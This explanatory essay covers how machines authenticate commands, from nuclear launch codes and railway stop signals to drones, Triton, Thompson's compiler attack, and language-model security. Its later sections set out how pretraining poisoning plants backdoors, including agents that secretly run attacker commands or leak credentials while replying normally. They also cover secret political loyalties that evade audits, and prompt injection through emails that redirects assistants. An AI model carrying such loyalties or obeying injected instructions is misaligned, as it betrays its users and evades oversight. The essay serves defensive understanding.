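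Minuteman crews also check that a launch order is genuine. They keep a code, called an authenticator, in a sealed envelope inside a safe with two locks, so that neither officer can open it alone. When an order arrives, both officers compare its code with the one in the envelope, and if they agree that the order is valid, they turn their keys together. A second crew in another launch centre has to do the same. Each step makes a false launch less likely but adds a way for a genuine order to fail, such as a lost envelope, an absent officer or an officer who doubts the order.

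A missile crew cannot use a matching code to check the judgement behind a launch order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. His superiors had a practical reason to dislike the question, since crews who made up their own minds about the president might disobey a genuine order. Their position also means that crews offer no protection against a bad order from the top.

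The best-documented mishaps began with mistakes, and none of them with an intruder:

- On 20 February 1971, an operator at the US warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain sent broadcasters a real emergency order instead of the weekly test. It carried the code word that the stations held in sealed envelopes, yet many of them ignored or overlooked it and went on with their programmes. The centre took about 40 minutes to send a cancellation with the right code word.
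- On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellites and radars, which showed nothing.
- In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistook six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads for unarmed ones and loaded them onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody missed the warheads for about 36 hours.
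- In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour because of a hardware fault.

The stations that kept broadcasting in 1971 were right, and the threshold rule supports their decision, because an emergency message that arrives at the hour of the weekly test is far more likely to be a mistake than a warning of war. But the same habit would have made them miss a real warning. Narang cites Minot as an example of the complacency that can grow where weapons stand ready for use in peacetime. No mishap on the list led to a launch, which is some evidence that the checks work, but weaker evidence that they would hold up against someone trying to fool them.

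### Delegating before the line is cut

A lock that needs a code from the capital may leave a country defenceless if an attack destroys the capital first. In May 1957, Eisenhower authorised US forces in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions if there was no time for the president to decide. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority, according to Feaver and Geers. One plan called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or nobody could find him. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changes so that the response could be limited to one country.

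Feaver and Geers set out the case for this practice, known as pre-delegation. It works however badly the enemy damages communications, and it costs almost nothing compared with building a network that could survive any attack. It also keeps legal authority with the president, who can write the conditions as narrowly as he likes. The alternative is to wait for command to pass down the line of succession, from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. Many of these people could die in the same attack, and few of the survivors would be ready to run a nuclear war.

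The main argument against pre-delegation is that a commander who must be able to act when every link is dead has to hold all the codes in advance, and could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Preventing such a launch then depends entirely on the integrity of a few officers. The president also has to set conditions for using the authority in situations he can barely imagine, and would find it hard to take the authority back during a fast-moving crisis.

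Feaver and Geers find the case stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles once meant to shoot down bombers. These are useful for only a few minutes, so waiting for an order often means missing the chance. They would also explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which is less likely to escalate a war than a strike on enemy soil. In the rule, M is high and F is lower. Canadians might have put F higher, and Eisenhower worried about what the policy meant for allies.

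Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, so the harm from missing an order to retaliate (M) comes mostly from what the enemy expects beforehand. An enemy who thinks the order will never get through may be more willing to attack. That gives governments a reason to reveal some of their arrangements, though Feaver and Geers warn that revealing too much would help an enemy defeat those arrangements.

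Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, but that they differ in when. A force that fails safe cannot use its weapons without word from the centre, while in one that fails deadly, the people holding the weapons can fire them even when the centre has gone silent. He says the United States delegated in peacetime during the Cold War, and thinks China waits until very late, perhaps until after it has suffered a nuclear strike. In his view, Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would have to loosen it early in a war with India, because it could not trust its communications to survive. States hide these arrangements, so Narang infers much of this from their strategies and presents the Pakistani case as a hypothesis.

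Arceneaux puts Russia in the same group as Pakistan in Narang's scheme, as a state that keeps its warheads in central storage in peacetime and quickly loosens control over them in a crisis. He concludes that approaching Russia's red lines makes nuclear use more likely, even if nobody crosses them.

The threshold rule helps to explain why a state would change its settings. An apparent launch order is almost certainly an error in peacetime but may well be genuine in a war, so a wartime crew can reasonably ask for less proof. But false alarms also become more common in a war, and the last people who can catch them are tired officers who have rarely handled live weapons.

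### Stop signals that anyone can send

Railways have mostly made the opposite choice. In Poland, a radio signal called radio-stop sets off the emergency brake on every train that receives it. After a series of false stops in August 2023, the security website Niebezpiecznik explained that the signal needs no authentication and that the instructions for producing it are public. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that signals in the north-west delayed more than 20 services overnight, and that the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin also played over railway radios. Two days later, police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a police officer, for stopping trains in the north-east.

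Politicians suspected Russian sabotage, while Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks. Pranks of this kind were already routine. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's state audit office, counts the signals sent by unauthorised or unknown people:

| Period | False stop signals | Minutes of delay to trains |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 |
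| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 |

That makes 1,971 false stops and about 72 hours of delay in under four years, or a little over two minutes per signal. One faulty software update in March 2022 caused about 30 times as much delay in roughly a day, by NIK's figures, and led to the cancellation of 457 trains.

These numbers are a good argument for leaving the signal open. Anyone on the railway who sees a car stuck on a crossing may have seconds to stop a train. A signal that needed a key could fail because the key had expired or the locomotive came from another company. If leaving it open prevented one collision in those years, that was probably worth 72 hours of delay. Ireneusz Merchel, the head of the company that runs the network, told Radio Kraków that the signal exists to prevent dangerous situations. After a suspicious stop, the dispatcher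 and the driver talk immediately, and if there is no danger the train moves on within minutes.

Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) sees more danger. When police caught a man who had been stopping trains in Lower Silesia since March 2024, the agency said he had risked a large-scale disaster. Each party has some interest in its own version, since the company wants to reassure passengers and the agency is announcing an arrest. Merchel's account fits the average false stop better, but rare cases may be worse, such as a stop that strands a crowded train in a tunnel. Drivers who expect pranks may also become slower to believe a real signal.

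The harm from false stops can also grow faster than their number. Halting one train delays it by a few minutes, but halting hundreds at once, and again whenever they start to move, could paralyse a country during a mobilisation. If false stops cost nothing to send, more people will send them once they learn from the news how easy it is.

A middle option between an open signal and a locked one is to obey every stop and identify the sender afterwards. The Polish network took some steps in this direction in 2020, when it told its regional offices to check that radios had identification numbers and to investigate any alarm that arrived without one. These measures don't block an outsider's signal, but they help to distinguish outsiders from careless staff, who send some of the false stops.

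### The brake at the end of the train

On long American freight trains, a small radio device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes at the rear when the driver orders it to. In July 2025, CISA warned that the link between the device and the locomotive has no authentication (CVE-2025-1727), so an outsider with a suitable radio could send the brake command. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the researcher Neil Smith found the weakness in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005.

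Smith says the association wanted real-world proof, not just laboratory proof, which he could hardly supply without endangering a train. The association disputed his claims in 2016. A second researcher, Eric Reuter, presented the same weakness at a conference in 2018, and Smith reported it to CISA again in 2024. The railways then planned to begin replacing about 70,000 devices in 2026. The fault is in the shared protocol, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned for existing devices.

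The argument for open stop signals is weaker here, because this stop may not be safe. CISA warns that a forged command could cause a sudden halt or make the brakes fail. Smith says an attacker could send one from very far away with equipment costing less than $500. But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, says an attack would require access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks unlikely. CISA knew of no case of anyone using the weakness.

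That clean record supports only part of what the industry did. As long as nobody forges brake commands, nearly every command is genuine, and the device on the last wagon should obey. But the record doesn't justify leaving the link open for 20 years, because an attacker waiting for a special occasion leaves no record beforehand. The threshold rule covers only how a device should act when its channel is poor, not how long its owner should tolerate that channel.

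### When no order comes

Late on 23 June 2026, the digital radio network that connects German train drivers with their control centres failed across the country. Deutsche Bahn, the national operator, halted all trains, and service began to resume almost two and a half hours later, according to Telegraph India's *Passengers stranded after communication system failure cripples Germany's rail network* (2026). The company treated the silence as a reason to stop, without anyone having sent a stop order to each train.

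Every machine that depends on a command link needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. An attacker can trigger that response by jamming the link, without a key or any knowledge of the protocol. Jamming can stop a machine that is programmed to stop when it loses contact, or send home one that is programmed to return. Designers should therefore choose a response that would be acceptable even if a stranger triggered it.

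Stopping passes this test for a train at a station, because a train stopped there is in a safe state. The dead-man's switch, which applies the brakes when the driver stops responding, is based on the same reasoning. Polish locomotives carry such an alertness device alongside the radio-stop receiver, according to an earlier audit by NIK. Software, including an AI service, can usually stop too, though the people who depend on it may suffer.

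An aeroplane that loses its command link has no safe state in which it can wait indefinitely. A small drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs down, but a winged one has to keep moving, and both must eventually land or crash. Many drones are therefore programmed to fly back to a chosen point when they lose the link. To do this they need to know their position, but a jammer strong enough to cut the control link may also block satellite navigation. Flying back can also lead the enemy to the operator.

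The program that takes over when a drone loses its link can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control from another ground station. In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan as it headed for the Tajik border. After a fighter shot out its engine, the link came back and the operators steered the drone into a mountain.

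A pilot who loses radio contact follows a third rule, to carry on. Under US rules, a pilot in clear weather continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows the last agreed route at a height the rules specify. Halpern and Moses's generals had no such agreed default, but pilots and controllers both know the rule, so controllers can clear the way without hearing from the aircraft.

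During alerts, the US Strategic Air Command sent bombers towards the Soviet Union with instructions to fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to attack. If a bomber's radio had broken, its crew would have missed any such order and turned back, but the silence could not have started a war.

British missile submarines follow the fourth approach and act on orders given beforehand. Narang notes that the crew has everything it needs on board to launch. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and it stays in a safe on the submarine. The commander first has to decide whether the radio is silent because Britain has been destroyed or because the equipment has failed.

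### Perimeter

Soviet engineers tried to automate that judgement. Their system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 to ensure retaliation even if a surprise attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described how it worked. A senior official first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, using sensors for shock waves, radiation and air pressure. If it detected them, it checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down on the assumption that someone was left to give orders. If the lines were dead, it passed the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders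 to the surviving missiles.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how much of this existed. In the early 1990s, one general described a fully automatic system, another said the leadership had rejected automatic launch as too dangerous, and a Party adviser said the system worked but people had to activate it. Later accounts mostly agree that humans made the final decision. In the journalist David Hoffman's account, there were three duty officers in the bunker.

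By Yarynich's account, Perimeter was less reckless than its nickname suggests. A dead line alone could not trigger it, so neither enemy jamming nor a telephone fault could set it off. It acted on silence only if the leaders had already switched it on and there was also physical evidence that is hard to fake. Yarynich also argued that it gave the leaders a reason to wait. If a warning was doubtful, they could switch Perimeter on and do nothing else, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

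That argument holds only if they trusted the system both to work and not to act by mistake. Once it was on, the remaining safeguards were some sensors and a few officers who could not reach anyone above them. The officers would also have known that everything they saw matched what the system's designers had told them to expect after an attack, which would have made it harder for them to doubt that one had happened. If the leaders died before anyone switched the system on, it would have done nothing.

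### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Lost links are routine for most drones in the war in Ukraine. Both armies use large numbers of small attack drones, each steered by radio by a pilot watching video from its camera. Both also jam radio signals near the front, often in the last few hundred metres before the target, where the drone flies low and the pilot's signal is weakest. Flying home is rarely useful for a cheap drone carrying a bomb, so designers have looked for ways to let it finish the mission without the link.

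One way to protect a drone from jamming is to control it through an optical fibre instead of by radio. The drone unwinds the hair-thin fibre behind it, often for ten kilometres or more, and the fibre carries the pilot's orders out and the picture back. Radio jammers do not affect the fibre, and the drone is harder to detect because it sends out no radio signal. The pilot keeps full control until impact and can still break off the attack. However, the drone has to carry a heavy spool, which leaves less room for explosives, and the fibre can snag or break.

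The other answer is to let the drone's computer make more of the decision. In the most common version, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the computer keeps it in view, steering the last stretch by itself if the link fails. The drone is then acting on a prior order, though one only seconds old. Developers on both sides are also working on drones that search an area and choose targets by themselves, which leaves a jammer little to attack.

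Unlike the cable, this second answer also takes control away from the operator. A drone that no longer needs the link can keep flying despite the enemy's jamming, but she cannot call it off if she sees a child beside the vehicle while the link is down. The longer it can fly on its old orders, the more can change after she gave them. A few seconds of automatic steering towards a chosen vehicle adds little to the risk that people already accept with a guided missile. An hour's search over a village adds much more, because the computer must then determine which objects the order covers.

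The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Most autonomous weapons must pass reviews by senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

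The 2012 version barred an unmanned weapon that relies on a person to choose its targets from selecting targets that no authorised operator had chosen when communications fail. A drone could still complete its run at a vehicle the pilot had already marked, but it could not pick another vehicle itself. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its operators intended, and otherwise to break off or ask for further input. A jammed weapon can't ask, so outside those limits it must break off, which is what the jammer wants. An army losing most of its drones to jamming will be tempted to allow a longer time and a larger area.

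## Machines altered before the order arrives

Jamming disrupts a drone's link but leaves the drone as its owner built it. If someone has altered the machine itself, the operator can send a genuine order over a perfect link and get a different action, or none.

### Triton

In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down the process they protected. The owner investigated and found malicious software, later named Triton. The controllers belonged to a safety instrumented system, which monitors a plant separately from the equipment that runs it and stops the process when conditions become unsafe. Nozomi Networks' *TRITON* describes such systems as the last line of automated safety defence.

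Engineers trust a safety system largely because it is separate from the ordinary controls. Suppose a plant's ordinary controls let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to react one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 years, but an intruder who controls both systems can cause them together at any time.

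At the Saudi plant, the attacker reached the safety system through the ordinary control system, which was in some way integrated with it, according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*. The attacker took over the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers and used it to reprogram them. Staff had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows such changes.

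Each controller runs its program on several processors and compares the copies. This comparison failed, so some controllers entered a safe state and shut down the process, according to a report by the security firm FireEye quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that FireEye's Mandiant division judged "with moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had caused the shutdown by accident.

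*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) calls the shutdown fortunate, and luck did play a part. Redundant processors mainly protect against broken hardware. They exposed Triton because the altered code made their results disagree, and an attacker who had changed every copy in the same way might have passed the comparison. But the controllers responded as they did by design, because their designers treated an uncertain controller state as unsafe, as ISO/IEC's specification does for AI systems. If the controllers had only turned on a warning light, the attacker might have had time to fix the mistake.

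### A compiler that corrupts its successors

A plant can compare a controller's program with a saved copy, but that doesn't help if the copy was corrupt from the start. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how this can happen without leaving any trace in the source code.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the file of instructions that the machine runs. The compiler is also a program, and its makers usually compile it with an earlier version.

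Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also copy any amount of extra code. He then shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code does not. Programmers in the language C write "\v" for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first compiler to accept "\v" needs the number 11 in its source. Once that compiler works, its makers can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". After that, every new compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

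The attack combines these two ideas:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler translates the login program, which checks passwords, it makes the program also accept a password that the attacker has chosen.
2. He adds a second rule, which copies both rules into the result whenever the compiler translates a compiler.
3. He compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
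4. He deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reading it reveals nothing wrong. Recompiling it doesn't help, because the corrupted compiler puts the rules back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could also corrupt a loader, which puts programs into memory, or a processor's microcode, where the change would be harder to find.

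His conclusion is stronger than necessary. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) showed how to check a suspect compiler using a second compiler obtained elsewhere. The checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result will not match the suspect file, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions, but it should behave as the source specifies. The checker then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the new file should match the suspect file bit for bit, because two compilers that behave the same way will translate the same source identically.

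The method assumes that the second compiler does not contain the same trick. It may have bugs, or even its own backdoor, as long as these do not affect this translation. The compilation must also give the same output every time. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GNU C compiler and one deliberately corrupted compiler. An attacker now has to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

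### What a signed measurement proves

Even if a manufacturer ships a trustworthy program, someone may replace it on the device. Secure boot defends against this. When device 7 powers up, it first runs a small program fixed in its chip, which checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program then checks the one after it in the same way, and so on.

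Remote attestation lets the operator check which programs a device started. Before each program starts, the one already running computes the new program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. This hash, called the measurement, goes to a security chip, which adds it to a record that software can't erase without a restart. To check the device, the operator sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the record. If an intruder has replaced the main program, the replacement can still falsely report that the valve is closed, but it can't remove its own fingerprint from the record.

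The signature proves that a chip with the right key recorded these programs at start-up and that the answer is recent, but not that the programs are still unchanged. Triton altered the safety controllers while they were running, so a measurement at start-up would not have detected the change. A captured device may also be able to pass the operator's question to a healthy device and return that device's answer, unless something ties the chip's key to a particular device.

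A correct measurement also doesn't prove that a program is harmless. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds's network-management software while the company was building it. The updates carried the company's genuine signature, so a customer who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

### Poisoned training data

An operator can also measure the file of a language model's weights, its adjustable values, to confirm that it is the one the developer released. But the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from source code that specifies it, and developers cannot yet reliably work out that behaviour by reading the weights.

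Developers take much of the text for pretraining, the first stage of training, from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker can publish documents that repeatedly connect a trigger with a behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict all the text, including these documents, so the model may learn the connection. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so they do not reveal the behaviour.

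Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers by 2017, and Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that backdoors in language models could survive safety training. Studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is a very large amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among this text.

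Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. This is probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. In smaller experiments, including some on later stages of training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

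The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour across the full course of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

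With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string the attacker had to place in front of the agent. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned models.

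These results do not show that the 250-document finding holds for agents. In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run. The attack worked better on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced ones to be at least as vulnerable. But all three of their models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show what happens when larger models are also trained on more clean data.

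The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate that text posted in web comments has about a 0.13% chance of ending up there. Placing 250 documents would then take roughly 200,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Developers can filter their data, but the poisoned text in Hu and colleagues' most effective attack read like ordinary technical prose.

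### Finding and removing a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing them in advance. The scanner relies on three regularities: backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the text used to poison them, a trigger changes their internal activity in a recognisable way, and an incomplete trigger often works. It extracts memorised text from the model and ranks phrases in that text by how closely they resemble triggers.

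Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. But the scanner needs access to the model's files, and it works less well when the hidden behaviour varies. A trigger may also be a topic or a tone, with no fixed wording to find. One of the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books.

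Theorists disagree less than their titles suggest about whether backdoors can be detected in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the behaviour. If training can learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof seems sound, but it assumes the defender has a supply of triggering inputs, which few defenders have before an attack.

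An attacker who trains a model for a client, and so controls more than the data, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). For some simple models, the backdoor is undetectable even if the client can inspect all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended this stronger result to common types of image classifier by writing the backdoor directly into the weights and hiding it under random noise. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

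The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with similar noise added. A defender who has the original file can compare it with the delivered model or check a signed measurement. Measurements therefore help when someone alters an honest developer's model on its way to the customer, but not when the developer planted the backdoor.

Removing a backdoor is also unreliable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, further clean training sometimes weakened the backdoor slightly, and in Choudhary and colleagues' it worked on some models but not others. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models that switched language after a known trigger, suppressing the switch by turning off certain internal features. But the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, and a defender usually will not know the trigger.

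Operators can also limit what a backdoored agent can do. Whatever its trigger, the agent has to issue a command to do damage on a computer, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and giving agents few permissions. The check has to look at the commands rather than the agent's replies, because the backdoored agent in *SilentCall* (2026) gave the user the same reply whether or not it had also sent login credentials to an attacker.

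### Hidden loyalties

Checking commands does little against a model that causes harm through its advice. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that AI systems with secret loyalties, which would advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally, could help a small group seize power. Such a model might carry out its operator's orders except when the hidden party's interests were at stake. It would not need a fixed trigger or response, so a scanner might have no phrase to detect.

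Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a narrow secret loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of the test conversations that involved a different politician.

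The auditors could talk to the models but not inspect the weights. Using five standard questioning techniques, they found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation would bring out the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name instead, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. With both pieces of information, an automated auditor drew out the behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the smallest model. But the same model without the special training produced similar responses in 70% of conversations.

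A few alarming conversations are therefore weak evidence of a loyalty, and a model's denial does not help rule one out. A better test changes only the beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger did this and drew out the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the chosen politician, compared with 4–8% for four others. Auditors should also compare the model with a version from before the suspected training, if they can get one. Both tests require auditors to guess who the beneficiary might be, and trying every plausible name in every plausible situation would take a very large number of tests.

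The experiment may make real loyalties look harder to find than they would be. Lamerton and Roger's models showed the behaviour less reliably outside the prepared test conversations, and a loyalty that rarely appears is hard to detect but also of limited use to the person it serves. Installing it also took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples. The auditors might have done better with access to the weights. Lamerton and Roger made these models for the study, so the models are evidence that such a loyalty is possible, not that anyone has put one into a model in public use.

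A clear preference for one party would not show that somebody had planned it, because a model can pick up a bias from ordinary web text. Evidence of intent has to come from the training data and from records of who changed it. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of their training data for suspicious content. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were poisoned, and when about 3% was poisoned, one of the three samples given that rating was. These counts are small, but even one poisoned sample gives investigators a lead.

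Training data that looks clean does not prove that a machine is unaltered. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted preferences using data that kept its effect through 11 kinds of defence. The training records may be unreliable too, because an insider who planted a loyalty might be able to edit them. They are more reliable if a second person has to approve each change to the training data and someone outside the team keeps a copy.

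## AI systems that read instructions and data in the same text

An attacker can redirect an AI agent by writing an instruction into an email, web page or document that the agent later reads. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022, and NIST also calls it agent hijacking. The attacker does not need to plant a backdoor during training, alter the model, block the operator's orders or break into a network.

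### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a single list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. When a company runs an email assistant on such a model, its software builds this list from the company's standing instructions, then the user's request, and then whatever the assistant's tools return. The model calculates the next token from the whole list, the software adds that token to the list, and the process repeats.

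The software puts markers between the parts of the input and can strip out forged ones, so the model can receive a reliable label for each part. But the labels are also tokens. Every token feeds into the same calculation, and only training determines how much a label matters. Device 7, by contrast, handles orders and sensor readings with different pieces of code, so a reading can't become an order.

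Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the software fetches three messages and adds them to the model's input. A colleague wants to move a meeting, a shop confirms a delivery, and a gardening newsletter includes a line asking any AI system that summarises it to write in rhyme. If the summary comes out in rhyme, the model has followed an instruction from the newsletter's author, who had no authority to give it.

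Hidden instructions can do more harm when the assistant can send email. Anthropic's *System Card* for its AI model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. An assistant that complies forwards them as if the user had asked. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because he can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

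Authenticating the messages would not help, because the newsletter is genuine and the user wanted the assistant to read it. The assistant also can't ignore every instruction in an email, because the colleague's request to move the meeting is an instruction and the summary should mention it. If the user writes "deal with whatever my colleague needs", the assistant should act on the request. Whether a sentence counts as an order depends on what the user meant.

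### The confused deputy

Programmers met a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records. When a customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

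The customer had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that authority on his behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was acting for when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

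Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits whoever holds it to use that file. The customer hands the compiler a capability for his output file instead of typing its name. He can't hand over one for the billing file because he doesn't have one. The compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics, and it never has to work out whose permission applies.

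An email assistant is also a deputy, because it has the user's access to her mailbox and reads text written by strangers. Hardy's compiler always treated a file name as a file name, and its only error was in whose permission it used. A language model can make that error and can also treat a stranger's text as a request.

### Why databases could be fixed

SQL injection looks like the same fault. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting whatever a visitor typed between single quotation marks. A visitor named O'Brien can break it by accident, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker types the apostrophe deliberately and puts a command after it.

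The remedy, called a parameterised query, is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command with a blank in place of the text, then fills in the blank, so nothing in the text can change the command. This also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because the defence doesn't depend on recognising them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models allow no such remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so every defence tries to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He therefore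 advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the damage with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language model.

This is a convincing argument that the model itself offers no guarantee, but it is less informative about how often attacks will succeed. People also take in instructions and data through the same senses, and most would ignore a newsletter that told them to mail their bank card to its author. A model could in principle learn to be at least as dependable. However, an attacker can test thousands of wordings on a model, which he can't do with a bank clerk.

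### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, and many have reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ten of the defences mainly addressed prompt injection, and two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

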